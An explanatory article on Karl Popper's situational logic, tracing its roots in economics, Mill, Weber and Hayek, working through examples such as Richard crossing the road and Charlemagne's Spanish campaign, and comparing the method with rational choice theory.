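# Situational logic: explaining actions by aims, information and circumstances instead of psychology

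## Explaining actions with and without psychology

Situational logic is a method for explaining what people do without hypotheses about their character or feelings. The investigator describes the situation a person acted in, including the person's aims and knowledge, until it is clear why the action fitted that situation. Karl Popper (1902–1994), the Austrian-born philosopher best known for his view that scientific theories must be open to refutation, proposed the method for the social sciences in general and also called it situational analysis. He set it out in *The Poverty of Historicism* and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), both of which he began around the start of the Second World War. *The Open Society* started as a chapter of *The Poverty of Historicism*, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, and the two books share many arguments. Popper returned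 to the method in a 1961 lecture and a 1967 paper.

A woman drives to a petrol station late on a Friday evening and waits forty minutes to fill a tank that is already half full. Her brother might explain this by her temperament, saying that she has always been a worrier, that she dreads being stranded, and that she caught her neighbours' alarm when she saw them drive off to queue. Another explanation does not mention her temperament. She works at a hospital sixty kilometres away, which no bus serves, and has five shifts the following week. That afternoon she heard on the radio that petrol tanker drivers would strike from Saturday, perhaps for a week, and half a tank would last her only until Wednesday. Anyone who had to reach that hospital and had heard that report would have good reason to queue.

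The explanation without temperament uses the main terms of Popper's method. An *aim* is what the agent (the person who acts) is trying to bring about, stated as a feature of the situation and not as a felt wish. The woman's aim is to get to five shifts. *Information* means the theories and facts the agent has to act on, true or false. The strike report counts as information even if the union had called off the strike an hour earlier. The *situation* is everything the explanation uses: the woman's aim and information, the half-empty tank, the distance, the other drivers, the union and the station's opening hours. To connect this description to the trip, the explanation assumes that she acted appropriately to her situation. Popper calls this assumption the rationality principle.

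Now suppose that by midnight the station has run out of fuel, and so have most others in the region. *Psychologism* is the view that laws or facts of individual psychology must ultimately explain such an event, for instance a law about how fear spreads through a crowd. *Methodological individualism* is the rule that investigators should explain social events through the actions of individuals. It excludes the explanation that "the nation lost its nerve", because a nation is not an individual, but it leaves open what explains each driver's action. Popper accepted methodological individualism and rejected psychologism.

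How much the individualist rule excludes depends on which facts about individuals it allows. Gorton, in *Popperian Situational Analysis*, addresses this using a classification by the social theorist Steven Lukes. The narrowest version of the rule admits only facts about bodies and brains. A looser version admits facts about consciousness, such as aggression or gratification, and a still looser one admits notions such as power and cooperation, which involve other people but no particular institution. The most permissive version also admits facts such as voting or cashing a cheque, which make no sense without an electoral or a banking system. Popper required facts of this institutional kind, and Lukes wondered why Popper still called himself an individualist. Gorton answers that Popper was opposing the "methodological collectivist", who believes that a national spirit or a general will controls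 what individuals do. Gorton also calls the remaining doctrine "rather trivial", which seems fair, since it rules out very little that a social scientist would want to say about a petrol shortage.

### Mill's psychologism

Popper took John Stuart Mill as the main representative of psychologism. In the last of the six books of *A System of Logic Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843), Mill considered whether human affairs can be studied scientifically, as nature can. According to Ryan (1970), he wanted to show that people can know human nature, in individuals and in society, as well as they know physical things. Mill argued that people do not become a different kind of substance when they come together, so the laws of society can only be the laws of what people think, feel and do in one another's company. The most basic laws in his scheme are the laws of mind, such as the law that ideas which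 have often occurred together tend to recall each other. A science of character would use these laws, together with the circumstances in which people grow up, to derive how different kinds of person develop. Social science would build on the laws of mind and the science of character. On this view, a regularity that a historian finds in the record is only an empirical generalisation until someone connects it with human nature.

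Mill thought that no one could calculate the course of history from human nature. In a passage that Gorton quotes, he wrote that after "the first few terms of the series" the influence of earlier generations on later ones outweighs everything else, and that the chain of actions and reactions between people and circumstances becomes too long for human faculties to compute. He recommended finding a generalisation in history first, then checking that it could have followed from the laws of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* traces his appreciation of the role of institutions in human development to his contact with the French followers of Saint-Simon and with the writings of Auguste Comte. His psychologism is a thesis about where explanation has to end, so he could hold it while granting that most of what shapes a given person is social.

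### Popper's answer

Popper replied in "The Autonomy of Sociology", chapter 14 of *The Open Society*. He took as his motto Karl Marx's claim that social existence determines people's consciousness and not the other way round. His first example is the rules of exogamy, marriage laws found in very different cultures that apparently serve to prevent inbreeding. A follower of Mill would try to explain these laws as the expression of an instinctive aversion to incest. Popper asked whether growing up under the laws might instead produce the aversion.

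The chapter's central argument is that a motive never explains an action by itself. Gorton gives the example of a man who wants to buy a television. In one market, his purchase adds to demand and helps push the price up. In another, it makes mass production more profitable and helps bring the price down. The man's desires and beliefs are the same in both markets, which differ in how many televisions are on sale and how many other people are buying.

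A defender of Mill can reply that the market is itself a product of the minds of earlier buyers, sellers and legislators. Popper answered that if psychology is to explain every institution, the explanation must eventually reach people who had minds but no institutions. No such people existed, because our ancestors lived in groups before they were human. Even if such people had existed, nobody could reconstruct the history of institutions from that starting point, as Mill had conceded. The point about ancestry is the stronger one, because our inability to calculate a result does not show that the premises fail to determine it. Storms obey the laws of physics even though meteorologists cannot calculate next year's storms.

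Popper added that people design few of their institutions. He compared the rest with the tracks that animals make through a dense forest. One animal pushes through, others follow because the going is easier there, and eventually there is a path that none of them set out to make, which changes where later animals go. Gorton gives the European market economy as a human case. It grew over centuries out of exchanges at medieval fairs, the relaxing of local tariffs and the spread of bookkeeping, and people were living with it before they recognised it as an institution. Popper gave the name "conspiracy theory of society" to the opposite belief, that wars, recessions and unemployment happen because powerful people want them. He thought that the main task of social science was to trace the unintended repercussions of intentional actions, and even that there is nothing for the social scientist to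 explain where people simply get what they intended. That last claim goes too far, because it is fair to ask why some plans succeed, but the petrol shortage illustrates his point. Drivers who each wanted a full tank emptied the station, which none of them wanted.

Sixteen years after *The Open Society*, Popper condensed the case into two theses in *The Logic of the Social Sciences*, a lecture to German sociologists. In thesis 22 he argued that psychology is a social science. Psychologists who study learning or thinking, and likewise psychoanalysts, have to use social ideas such as imitation, language or the family. Psychology therefore presupposes a description of the social environment and cannot be the foundation for one. In thesis 23 he turned to unintended consequences, with economic competition as his example. Competition is usually unwelcome to the competitors, yet it is usually an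 inevitable result of what they consciously plan. Popper allowed that a psychologist might explain some of the competitors' actions, but he denied that competition itself has a psychological explanation.

For example, two bakers on the same street may each cut prices a little to win customers from the other, and each match the other's cuts. They end up with the same customers as before and less profit per loaf. An explanation of this outcome has to mention three facts that aren't about anyone's mind: there are two bakers, customers can compare prices, and neither baker can bind the other to an agreement.

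Mill could have accepted all of this. He never claimed that social outcomes match anyone's wishes, and he expected to combine the laws of mind with circumstances, such as the number of bakers. Popper's example refutes only the view that minds alone explain social outcomes, which is narrower than Mill's view in *A System of Logic*. Thesis 22 has a similar limit, because language and imitation in turn depend on creatures able to learn. Popper claimed only that sociology can and must become independent of psychology "to a considerable extent". These arguments make it hard to treat psychology as the sole basis of social science, but they do not show that a particular action can be explained without it. To show that, Popper needed an example of a science that already explained actions without psychology.

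### Economics, Weber and Hayek

Popper drew situational logic from economics. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest* (1976), he described it as an attempt to generalise the method of economic theory (marginal utility theory) to the other social sciences. In thesis 25 of *The Logic of the Social Sciences*, he likewise introduced it as a result of the logical investigation of economics that applies to every social science.

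Marginal utility is the additional benefit that a person gets from one more unit of a good, given how much of it she already has. Normally each further unit brings less than the one before. A buyer with a fixed budget does best to spend each further euro where it brings the largest additional benefit, and she has nothing left to gain from moving money between two goods x and y when

MU(x) / p(x) = MU(y) / p(y),

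where MU stands for the marginal utility of a good and p for its price. If the price of x rises, the left side drops below the right, and she does better to buy less of x until the two sides are equal again. An economist can derive this change in her purchases from her budget, the prices and what she is after, without asking whether she is thrifty or anxious by nature. Popper wanted explanations of the same form for voters, generals and scientists, with aims in place of wishes and information in place of memories. The theory he started from was not free of psychology in its early days, however. William Stanley Jevons, one of the economists who introduced it in the 1870s, understood utility as a felt quantity of pleasure.

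Mill had described economics in much the same way. In the last book of *A System of Logic*, he presented political economy as a science that considers people only as seekers of wealth who can judge which means will get it. He and Popper would have derived the same behaviour from the same prices, but they differ over what the derivation rests on. Mill considered it a law of mind that people prefer a greater gain to a smaller one. Popper included the wish for gain, where there is one, in the description of the situation. His only remaining general assumption is that people act appropriately, which he called "almost empty" in *The Rationality Principle* (1967).

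The German sociologist Max Weber had already taken reasoning about means and ends outside economics. In *Economy and Society* (1922) he advised sociologists to begin with a purely rational course of action and measure real conduct against it. To analyse a panic on the stock exchange, the sociologist works out what investors would have done if no emotion had affected them, then brings in emotion to account for the difference. For a military campaign, the sociologist asks what the commanders would have done, given their ends, with adequate knowledge of the circumstances. Popper kept the simplified, typical actor with an aim and some means of reaching it. In thesis 24 of his lecture he also used the German name for Weber's kind of sociology, *verstehende Soziologie* (the sociology of understanding), and denied that it reduces to psychology. But he dropped Weber's use of emotion to explain the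 difference between rational and real conduct. When the action that Popper's investigator derives differs from the one that took place, the investigator looks for an aim or a piece of information that the description of the situation left out.

Popper took his modest view of what such explanations can achieve from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek distinguished "explanation in detail", which accounts for particular events, from "explanation in principle", which accounts for events of a certain type. In *The Rationality Principle*, Popper uses unemployment to illustrate the difference. Social scientists can hope to explain why it rises and falls with the seasons in the building trade, but can hardly ever say when it will next rise in the Midlands. Similarly, one can explain why strike reports produce queues at petrol stations but not predict how many cars will stand at a given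 pump on Friday night. Hayek also argued in the early 1940s, in *Scientism and the Study of Society*, that a theoretical social science has something to study only because human action produces order that nobody designed. In *Una faceta desconocida del Pensamiento de Popper*, Marqués places Popper even closer to the Austrian economists and regards his method as essentially analogous to their "praxeology", the study of action as purposive choice. Popper disagreed with Hayek mainly over how far the social scientist must adopt the agent's own view.

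### Three views of how to explain an action

Situational logic has two main rivals. Rational choice theory grew out of the same economics but is more exact. It assumes that an agent picks the option that best satisfies consistent preferences, given beliefs and constraints. Popper set no such conditions on what people want. The other rival is the view that psychology cannot be left out. Its defenders can point out that a colleague of the woman at the petrol station had the same five shifts, half tank and news, but stayed at home. They can also ask whether "she had the aim of getting to work" removes her wish from the explanation or only renames it. The three camps therefore disagree about how narrowly a situation determines what an agent will do, and what has to be added when it leaves several actions open.

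People who accept situational logic still disagree about the rationality principle. One dispute is whether it refers to the situation as the person sees it or as it actually is, which affects the explanation. If the union had called off the strike before the woman left home, her trip was appropriate to the situation as she saw it but pointless in the actual one. Popper also admitted that people sometimes fail to act appropriately at all, so it is unclear whether the principle is a law with exceptions, simply false or a rule for conducting research.

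## Popper's method: aims in place of wishes, information in place of memories

In the last three theses of his 1961 lecture, Popper described how to take the psychology out of an explanation. The English text is in *The Positivist Dispute in German Sociology* (1976), by Adorno, Albert and colleagues, along with Theodor Adorno's reply to the lecture. Popper's main instruction, in thesis 25, is to keep analysing the situation until everything that at first looked psychological, such as wishes, motives, memories and associations, has become part of the description of the situation. A man with certain wishes becomes a man who pursues certain aims, and a man with certain memories becomes one equipped with certain theories or information.

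### The conversion

A farmer sells half his cattle in August, months earlier than usual. His daughter explains that he longs to keep the farm his grandfather bought. He remembers with bitterness a drought ten years ago, when he kept the whole herd and had to pay three times the normal price for hay, and the sight of brown grass now fills him with dread.

An investigator can convert the daughter's account into these terms. The longing becomes the aim of getting the farm through to spring without defaulting on the bank loan. The bitter memory becomes the information that hay is very expensive by January after a dry summer. The dread becomes the theory that pasture in this state in August will not feed a full herd until winter. The investigator then adds what the daughter took for granted, such as the size of the barn, the terms of the loan and the date of the next cattle market, and can derive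 the sale from the full description.

The conversion leaves out the strength of the farmer's longing, his bitterness, his dread and the character traits that made him prone to them. A neighbour who sees farming purely as a business, and who has only read about the earlier drought, could have the same aim and the same information. If she also sold half her herd, the same explanation would apply. Strength of feeling matters only when aims compete. If the farmer also wants to keep his prize cows, the investigator has to state which aim takes priority, but needs to include nothing else about how much he cares.

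The information a person acts on can differ from what she believes. Frederick (2013), in *Popper, Rationality and The Possibility of Social Science*, points out that people often act on theories they accept without believing them, or even believe to be false. A navigator who fixes her position by the stars may calculate as if they were attached to a sphere that turns around the earth. She knows they are not, but the calculation is easier this way and the error is negligible. Anyone who tried to work out her calculations from her beliefs about astronomy would get them wrong.

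Frederick adds that the agent need not be consciously thinking about the aims and information, and that the investigator attributes to the agent those that anyone in that position would have, rather than discovering them by psychological methods. In a simplified model, they may not match what is in any actual person's mind, just as no planet is the point mass that astronomers use in their calculations.

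Miller (2012), in *The Rationality Principle Idealized*, points out that besides the view about psychological laws, Popper also attacked as psychologism the view that social explanations have to describe individuals' mental states, such as their motives and beliefs. Popper's case against psychological laws does not depend on replacing wishes with aims and memories with information. An investigator could describe the farmer's longing in full and still derive the sale by assuming that the farmer acted appropriately, without any law about how longing works. The replacement is Popper's case against describing mental states. This case is harder to make because an aim still belongs to a person, so attributing one may still describe a mental state.

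### Richard crosses the road

Popper introduced his worked example, a pedestrian called Richard, in a lecture at Harvard in 1963. (*The Rationality Principle* is an extract from that lecture.) Richard makes an odd series of movements as he crosses a busy street, and an observer wants to know why.

The physical part of Richard's situation includes moving and parked cars, other pedestrians and the island in the middle of the road. The social part includes institutions, a word Popper uses for more than organisations. Miller notes that an institution can be a person, such as a police officer directing traffic, a thing, such as a road sign, or an abstract rule, such as that traffic keeps to one side. Richard is in a hurry, so his aim is to get across quickly and safely. His information includes what he can see and hear, what the signals mean and which direction the cars will come from.

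Suppose the street is in London, where traffic keeps left. Cars are parked along the near kerb, and the nearest zebra crossing is two hundred metres away. The detour would take Richard several minutes, so he crosses where he is. He squeezes between two parked cars and stops, because a tall van hides the traffic. He leans out and looks right, since cars in the near lane come from there. He lets a taxi pass, hurries to the island and stops again, this time looking left. A bus is going by, so he sets off at an angle to pass behind it, then breaks into a run because a cyclist is coming up fast. The traffic and the rules of the road explain every stop and turn, though someone who could see Richard but not the traffic might think he was drunk.

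An investigator can also work out how Richard's path would change with the situation. In Paris, where traffic keeps right, he would look left first. If the zebra crossing were ten metres away, he would use it, and his path across the road would be nearly straight. Notturno (2013), in *Truth, Rationality, and the Situation*, stresses that the rationality principle contains no particular aim, including Richard's. A stunt performer whose job is to be hit by a slow car acts appropriately when he steps out in front of it.

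Popper leaves out that Richard might be humming a passage from Verdi or thinking about Sanskrit texts. Gorton, in *Popperian Situational Analysis*, notes that such thoughts could affect the crossing, for instance by distracting him. But they do not help the investigator, who wants to know how anybody in a hurry crosses a road like this one, because most people who do so are not having those thoughts.

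### Koertge's four steps

Noretta Koertge (1975), in *Popper's metaphysical research program for the human sciences*, put explanations of this kind into four steps:

1. Agent A was in a situation of type C.
2. In a situation of type C, the appropriate thing to do is X.
3. Agents always act appropriately to their situation.
4. Therefore, A did X.

When Richard stops at the edge of the parked cars, C is the situation of someone who wants to cross quickly and safely, knows that the nearest cars come from the right, and cannot see past a van. X is stopping to look right. Step 1 describes the situation, step 2 analyses it, step 3 is the rationality principle, and step 4 is the action the investigator wanted to explain. Step 4 follows from the first three by logic alone, and all three are needed.

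According to Popper, explaining something in any science means deducing a statement of it from a theory and initial conditions, the particular facts the theory is applied to. In a note to the English edition of his lecture in *The Positivist Dispute*, he added that in the social sciences the premises usually consist of a situational model and the rationality principle.

Step 2 takes the most work. Step 3 is the same in every explanation, and an investigator can often establish step 1 from records, but for step 2 she has to solve the agent's problem herself. To explain a chess player's move, she has to work out what the position required, and to explain the design of a bridge, she needs some engineering. Popper gave no general test of what is appropriate. Gorton finds his account "surprisingly and disappointingly vague" and interprets it as a very thin idea of rationality. Agents need not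 be selfish, want wealth or power, or reason from ends to means. Someone who stands for a national anthem because custom requires it also acts appropriately. The wording of step 2 also implies that only one act is appropriate, which is often untrue.

Because the explanation is a deduction, investigators can criticise it by checking its conclusion. If the premises are true and the reasoning is valid, the conclusion must be true, so a false conclusion means that at least one premise is false. Popper calls this the retransmission of falsity. With P1, P2 and P3 for the three premises and Q for the conclusion,

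if (P1 and P2 and P3) implies Q, and Q is false, then P1 or P2 or P3 is false.

Suppose Richard in fact walked out from behind the van without looking. Logic does not determine which premise the investigator should give up. Popper's policy is to keep step 3, although he thought it false as a universal statement, and to look for the mistake in the other two. Perhaps a police officer had stopped the traffic and waved Richard across. Gorton, following the political theorist James Farr, compares the principle to a searchlight. An investigator who assumes that an odd action was appropriate has a reason to look for the police officer she might otherwise have missed.

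Koertge thought that the schema fits a large part of human activity, but not all of it. It does not apply to behaviour that results from processes that criticism cannot influence, such as the knee-jerk reflex. It also does not apply to real creativity, since no description of a composer's situation contains the melody she will later invent. Koertge also extended the method to beliefs, so that an investigator can ask why it was appropriate for someone to adopt a theory.

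### Charlemagne and the letter

In thesis 25, Popper uses Charlemagne as his historical example. He says that his own aims and theories differ from Charlemagne's, but that he, and presumably his listeners, would have acted similarly in Charlemagne's situation, which includes Charlemagne's goals and knowledge. People can check this claim without sharing Charlemagne's feelings. Popper calls the result objective understanding.

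Popper did not say which action he had in mind, but the Spanish campaign of 778 is a suitable example. In 777, a Muslim governor at odds with the emir of Córdoba had come to Charlemagne's court and offered him the submission of cities in north-eastern Spain. Charlemagne led an army over the Pyrenees to Zaragoza, found the gates shut and eventually turned back, and Basques destroyed his rearguard on the way home. A historian might explain the decision to march by saying that Charlemagne aimed to gain a foothold south of the Pyrenees with little effort, and that his information included the governor's offer.

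Suppose someone finds a letter in which a trusted agent warned Charlemagne, before he set out, that Zaragoza would resist. Once the historian adds this warning to Charlemagne's information, marching no longer looks like an easy way to gain a foothold, and she has to change her reconstruction. She might conclude that he wanted plunder, or that he had some reason to distrust the agent. In thesis 26, Popper uses the discovery of a letter showing that Charlemagne's knowledge was different from what we had assumed to illustrate that evidence can correct a situational analysis.

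A historian who explained Charlemagne's campaign by his rashness could keep that explanation whether he marched on the strength of a promise or in spite of a warning, since a rash king might do either. But Popper exaggerates when he claims in the same thesis that hypotheses about psychology or character are hardly ever open to rational criticism. A historian can check whether Charlemagne was rash in his other campaigns, and psychologists can measure a trait before they use it to predict what someone will do. Popper's complaint is fair when the only evidence for the trait is the action it is supposed to explain.

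Situational explanations can also escape criticism, if the historian invents a new aim whenever a document contradicts the old one. Popper distinguished ad hoc hypotheses, which serve only to rescue a theory, from independently testable ones. By this standard, an aim explains Charlemagne's march no better than rashness does unless it has other consequences. If he was after plunder, he should have made for the richest places within his reach, and some record of the treasure or of who received it may survive.

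Popper used the method mainly in the history of science. Galileo explained the tides by the movements of the earth and rejected Kepler's view that the moon causes them. Popper explained this by reconstructing the problem Galileo was working on, where a biographer might suspect jealousy or stubbornness. Galileo wanted evidence that the earth moves, and he associated the idea that the moon acts on the sea with astrology. It was reasonable for someone with that aim and information to look for an explanation without the moon, even though the one he found was wrong.

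At a conference in Budapest, Notturno heard social scientists who never mentioned Popper use the same kind of reasoning to explain why NATO had not invited Slovenia to join in 1997, when it invited Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic. Some speakers relied mainly on political considerations and others on economic ones, but all presented the decision as rational. Many Slovenians preferred to say that madmen were running NATO, which Notturno regards as admitting that they had no explanation. His anecdote supports the claim that social scientists use situational logic without knowing the name. It also shows that situational logic can settle little by itself, since speakers with different models all arrived at the same decision. Many of the speakers predicted that NATO would admit Slovenia in 1999, but Slovenia did not join until 2004.

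### Typical events and single events

In *The Rationality Principle*, Popper distinguishes predicting the next lunar eclipse from explaining why lunar eclipses recur and why they happen only at full moon. An astronomer predicting the next one needs the laws of motion and the actual positions and velocities of the earth and moon at some date. A rough model is enough to explain why eclipses recur. Popper describes one with a fixed lamp for the sun, a small wooden earth that circles the lamp and a small moon that circles the earth. An eclipse happens when the earth's shadow falls on the moon, which is possible only at full moon, when the earth is between the lamp and the moon. If both circles lay in the same plane, there would be an eclipse every month. The model needs a tilt between the two planes (the real one is about five degrees) so that the moon usually passes above or below the shadow.

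The model contains no dates. The arrangement of the lamp and the two balls representing the earth and moon takes the place of particular initial conditions. The model does not move by itself, so Popper says that something has to "animate" it. In astronomy, Newton's laws do this. In the social sciences, the situational model corresponds to the arrangement of the lamp and balls, and the rationality principle corresponds to Newton's laws. Popper writes that the usual mistake is to suppose that a social model needs the human *anima*, or psyche, to set it in motion, and therefore needs psychological laws. But replacing wishes with aims has already removed the desires and hopes that such laws would describe.

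Popper did not construct a model for his example of seasonal unemployment among builders, but one is easy to supply. Frost makes it hard to lay bricks or pour concrete. A building firm wants to avoid paying workers who cannot work, knows roughly when the frosts begin and can dismiss people at a week's notice. Firms in that situation lay workers off in December and hire them again in March, whatever their owners' temperament. Like the wooden moon, this model does not predict dates or numbers.

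Popper admits that tests of such models are hard to come by and seldom clear-cut. Every model is an oversimplification, so when the facts do not fit, it is difficult to tell whether the model is wrong or merely rough. Comparing two models can sometimes give a clearer test. Suppose someone explains the same pattern by customers' preference for moving in before Christmas, which leads them to order houses in spring. Both models predict that employment will drop in winter in cold regions. Where winters are mild, employment should stay steady if frost is the cause, but should still drop in winter if customers' preference is. Neither pattern would be permanent because, as Gorton points out, regularities of this kind depend on institutions and change with them. For example, a law that paid firms to keep their builders through the winter would end the pattern caused by frost.

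The rationality principle is like Newton's laws in that an investigator can combine it with any aims and any information. Miller observes that Newton's laws could operate just as well in a universe with differently arranged planets, whereas in Niels Bohr's model of the atom the theory itself fixes how far the electrons are from the nucleus. Otherwise the principle and Newton's laws have little in common. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to calculate orbits and can test the laws on pendulums and falling stones as well as on planets, but nobody can calculate anything comparable from the rationality principle. Popper wanted it that way because he thought investigators should put their whole theoretical effort into the model. He also warned in *The Rationality Principle* that replacing the principle would make model-building arbitrary. An investigator who could assume that people act from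 fear in one model and from vanity in another could make almost any model fit the facts.

Historians, who explain single events, can also use the method, as the case of Charlemagne shows. According to Frederick, a historian deduces a particular action from a description of the concrete situation, while a theoretical social scientist deduces a type of action from a description of a typical situation. Both also use the rationality principle as a premise.

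Notturno goes further and holds that the method can only explain what has already happened. He writes that when we explain Richard's movements, we are not trying to predict how he will move the next time he crosses. This is too strict for typical situations. Anyone who knows the situation of building firms can expect layoffs next winter, and Popper himself writes of "explaining, or predicting" types of event. A single event is hard to predict because we lack details about the situation, such as where the taxi and the bus will be when Richard crosses tomorrow.

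### The zero method

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper gave a somewhat different first version of the method, which he called the zero method. The investigator constructs a model in which everyone acts with complete rationality, and perhaps has complete information as well, then uses it as a zero point for estimating how far people's actual behaviour deviates. Popper thought this was workable because people usually act more or less rationally, though hardly ever completely so, so even a simple model is a fair approximation.

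He referred to the economist Jacob Marschak's work on "money illusion", the tendency to react to sums of money instead of to what the money will buy. Let D(p, m) be the amount of some good that a household buys when p stands for the prices of all goods and m for the household's income. If all the prices and the income double, the household can afford exactly what it could afford before. Leaving savings and debts aside, a fully rational household therefore buys the same amount:

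D(2p, 2m) = D(p, m).

This is the zero against which the economist compares actual behaviour. If the household buys 4 per cent more restaurant meals after the doubling, the deviation is 4 per cent. The economist can measure it without a theory of why larger numbers on a payslip make people feel richer.

The zero method is close to Weber's procedure of comparing a stock exchange panic with what calm investors would have done, and Popper mentions traditional prejudice as a possible cause of deviation. In his later writings, he included in the model only the information the agent had, and he treated a deviation as a sign that the model was wrong. If the strike had already been called off when the woman drove to the petrol station, her trip is a deviation by the zero method, but it follows from a situational model that includes the radio report.

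The zero method works only where someone can calculate the fully rational course of action, which is easier for a household budget than for a medieval king. It also leaves the deviation from that course unexplained, so psychology could still be used to explain it. The later method leaves no deviation for psychology to explain, because the investigator repairs the model until it disappears. But the investigator then has to attribute to Marschak's household the theory that twice as many euros are worth more even when everything costs twice as much. It is doubtful that anyone holds this theory, and it seems more honest to call the household's behaviour "money illusion".

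Popper also changed his view of how the social sciences relate to the natural sciences. Gorton reports that in *The Poverty of Historicism* Popper considered the possibility of such a method "perhaps the most important difference" between them. In *The Rationality Principle* he instead emphasised how similar their explanations are.

### Institutions and individuals

Popper insists in thesis 25 that his method is individualistic, but many things in the situation he describes in thesis 27 are not individuals. The situation includes a physical world, with resources and barriers, and a social world of other people and institutions. His examples of institutions are a grocer's shop, a university institute, a police force, a law, the church, the state and marriage. He also counts coercive customs, such as harakiri in Japan, but not suicide in Europe. He says institutions correspond to some extent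 to physical things. Richard has to reckon with the rule that traffic keeps left just as he does with the parked van.

In Popper's view, the method is individualistic because only individuals act, whether in institutions, for them or through them. When a newspaper reports that the central bank has raised interest rates, the investigator looks for the committee members who voted and describes their situation, including the bank's legal mandate, the majority rule and the latest inflation figures. Popper calls what the bank did a quasi-action. The mandate and the majority rule stay in the explanation, and the investigator need not translate them into facts about individuals.

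Critics wondered whether Popper believed that institutions exist at all. He had written in *The Poverty of Historicism* that most objects of social science are theoretical constructions, and that even "the war" and "the army" are abstract concepts. He counted as concrete the people who are killed and the men and women in uniform. Peter Winch objected in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that nobody invented the idea of war merely to explain what happens when societies fight. The people fighting have the idea themselves, and it affects what they consider appropriate. Popper can accommodate this, because a soldier's understanding that his country is at war is part of his information. But Winch's objection does show that institutions are more than devices social scientists use to organise their observations.

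Unlike Winch, Popper's former students Joseph Agassi and Ian Jarvie took Popper to deny only that there are social wholes irreducible to individuals and their actions, according to Miller. Agassi called this position institutional individualism. In *Methodological Individualism* (1960), he argued that both sides of the usual dispute assume that social wholes, if they exist, must have aims and interests of their own. Collectivists conclude that nations and classes have aims because they exist, and their opponents conclude that nations and classes do not exist because only people have aims. Agassi rejected the shared assumption. An institution such as a central bank can exist and affect what people do without having aims of its own.

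Jarvie defended this position in *Concepts and Society* (1972) by comparing the members of a society to people finding their way with a map. To get what they want, they have to know where the institutions and hazards are and which routes lead to their goals. But the people who use this map also help to create the country it describes. Institutions can depend on individuals in general while each individual has to take them as given. Banknotes, for example, are worth something only as long as enough people treat them as worth something, but a shopper who decides that they are only paper still has to pay for her groceries.

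Adorno raised a different difficulty in his reply to Popper's lecture, in *The Positivist Dispute*. He agreed that psychology cannot be the foundation of the social sciences, but he thought Popper treated society as too external to people. Besides surrounding people with rules and obstacles, he said, society forms them "in their innermost core". For example, an investigator might list becoming head of her department as an employee's aim, and the firm's ranks and rules as her circumstances. This separates two things with the same origin, since nobody would have that aim in a society without firms.

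Popper could agree about the employee. His method allows an investigator to ask how she came to have her aim and to explain it by describing an earlier situation, much as Koertge does with beliefs, but it does not require this. Once the description includes the aim, the investigator can derive the action and stop, even when the aim is more puzzling than the action.

Adorno also thought that Popper had separated sociology from psychology too sharply, and gave fascism as an example. He did not believe that social psychology could explain fascism, but he argued that fascism would never have found a mass following in Weimar Germany if the authoritarian character type had not been so widespread, for social reasons. If he was right, converting wishes into aims and memories into information can leave out something important, because two populations with the same institutions and the same economic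 crisis might behave differently if one contained more authoritarians. Adorno gave no evidence for the claim in his reply. The study he mentioned, *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), was of Americans, so it could not establish how common the type had been in Germany before 1933.

Popper and Adorno disagreed most over what Adorno called totality, the dependence of every social phenomenon on the structure of society as a whole. Adorno conceded that probably no experiment could convincingly demonstrate this dependence, but he considered it more valid than any particular finding that researchers can verify. Popper excluded from science, at least for the time being, any proposed solution that was not open to factual criticism. The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf, in a report on the discussion also included in *The Positivist Dispute*, traced the disagreement to their different ideas of knowledge.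 Adorno thought that people could reproduce reality in thought, including its categories. Popper thought that knowledge was always a doubtful attempt to capture reality by imposing theories on it, and a historian's description of Charlemagne's situation is one of those theories.

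## Rational choice theory, and how far a situation fixes the act

Rational choice theory supplies the general test of appropriate action that Popper's method lacks, by assuming that the agent always picks the option that best satisfies her preferences. Economists can often use this test to derive one exact action where Popper's principle gives only a rough expectation, but they have to assume more about the agent than he did.

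### Preferences read from choices

Jevons thought of utility as a feeling, which nobody could measure. *How can neuroscience inform economics* (Camerer et al., 2004) describes how economists dropped the feeling in the 1940s and adopted the theory of *revealed preference*, which treats what a person prefers and what she chooses as the same thing. The theory requires her choices to be consistent, so a later purchase can refute it. Without that requirement, it would be circular to say that a shopper bought pears because she prefers them, since the purchase would be the only evidence of her preference.

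Suppose she spends 20 euros a week on fruit. In the first week apples cost 1 euro each and pears 2, and she buys 4 apples and 8 pears. In the second week apples cost 2 euros and pears 1, and she buys 8 apples and 4 pears. In each week she could have bought the other week's fruit for 16 euros. Her first purchase therefore reveals that she prefers 4 apples and 8 pears to 8 apples and 4 pears, and her second purchase reveals the opposite. Unless her tastes changed in between, no consistent set of preferences fits both weeks.

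Gorton (2006), in *Karl Popper and the Social Sciences*, gives two conditions that most versions of rational choice theory include. The agent can rank any two options, with ties allowed, and her ranking is transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. An economist can then assign each option a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for the options she prefers. Utilities show only the order of her preferences.

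Some striking results require only that each person's preferences be consistent. Suppose three councillors must choose between a park, a library and a swimming pool. Anna's order is park, library, pool. Ben's is library, pool, park, and Carla's is pool, park, library. Two of the three prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the park. Each councillor is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings can avoid all such trouble while meeting a few modest conditions. The cycle is an excellent example for Popper's purposes, because nobody intends it and it has nothing to do with anyone's temperament.

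When an agent does not know what her action will lead to, economists use *expected utility*. For an action a with possible outcomes x1 to xn,

EU(a) = p1 × u(x1) + p2 × u(x2) + ... + pn × u(xn),

where each p is the probability that the agent gives to an outcome if she does a, and u is the utility of that outcome. She chooses the action with the highest total. The utilities now have to record more than an order, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to derive them from choices between gambles. Set a man's utility for winning nothing at 0 and for winning 1,000 euros at 1. If he is indifferent between 400 euros for certain and an even chance of 1,000, his utility for 400 euros is 0.5. An economist can now predict a choice he has never faced. He should prefer a 30 per cent chance of 1,000 euros to a 50 per cent chance of 400, because 0.3 × 1 is more than 0.5 × 0.5.

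The man need not do this sum in his head. Camerer et al. call expected utility an "as if" tool because it requires only that he choose as if he had done it. People often violate such predictions in experiments, and these violations give the defenders of psychology much of their evidence. But the experimenters discover the violations by watching what people choose.

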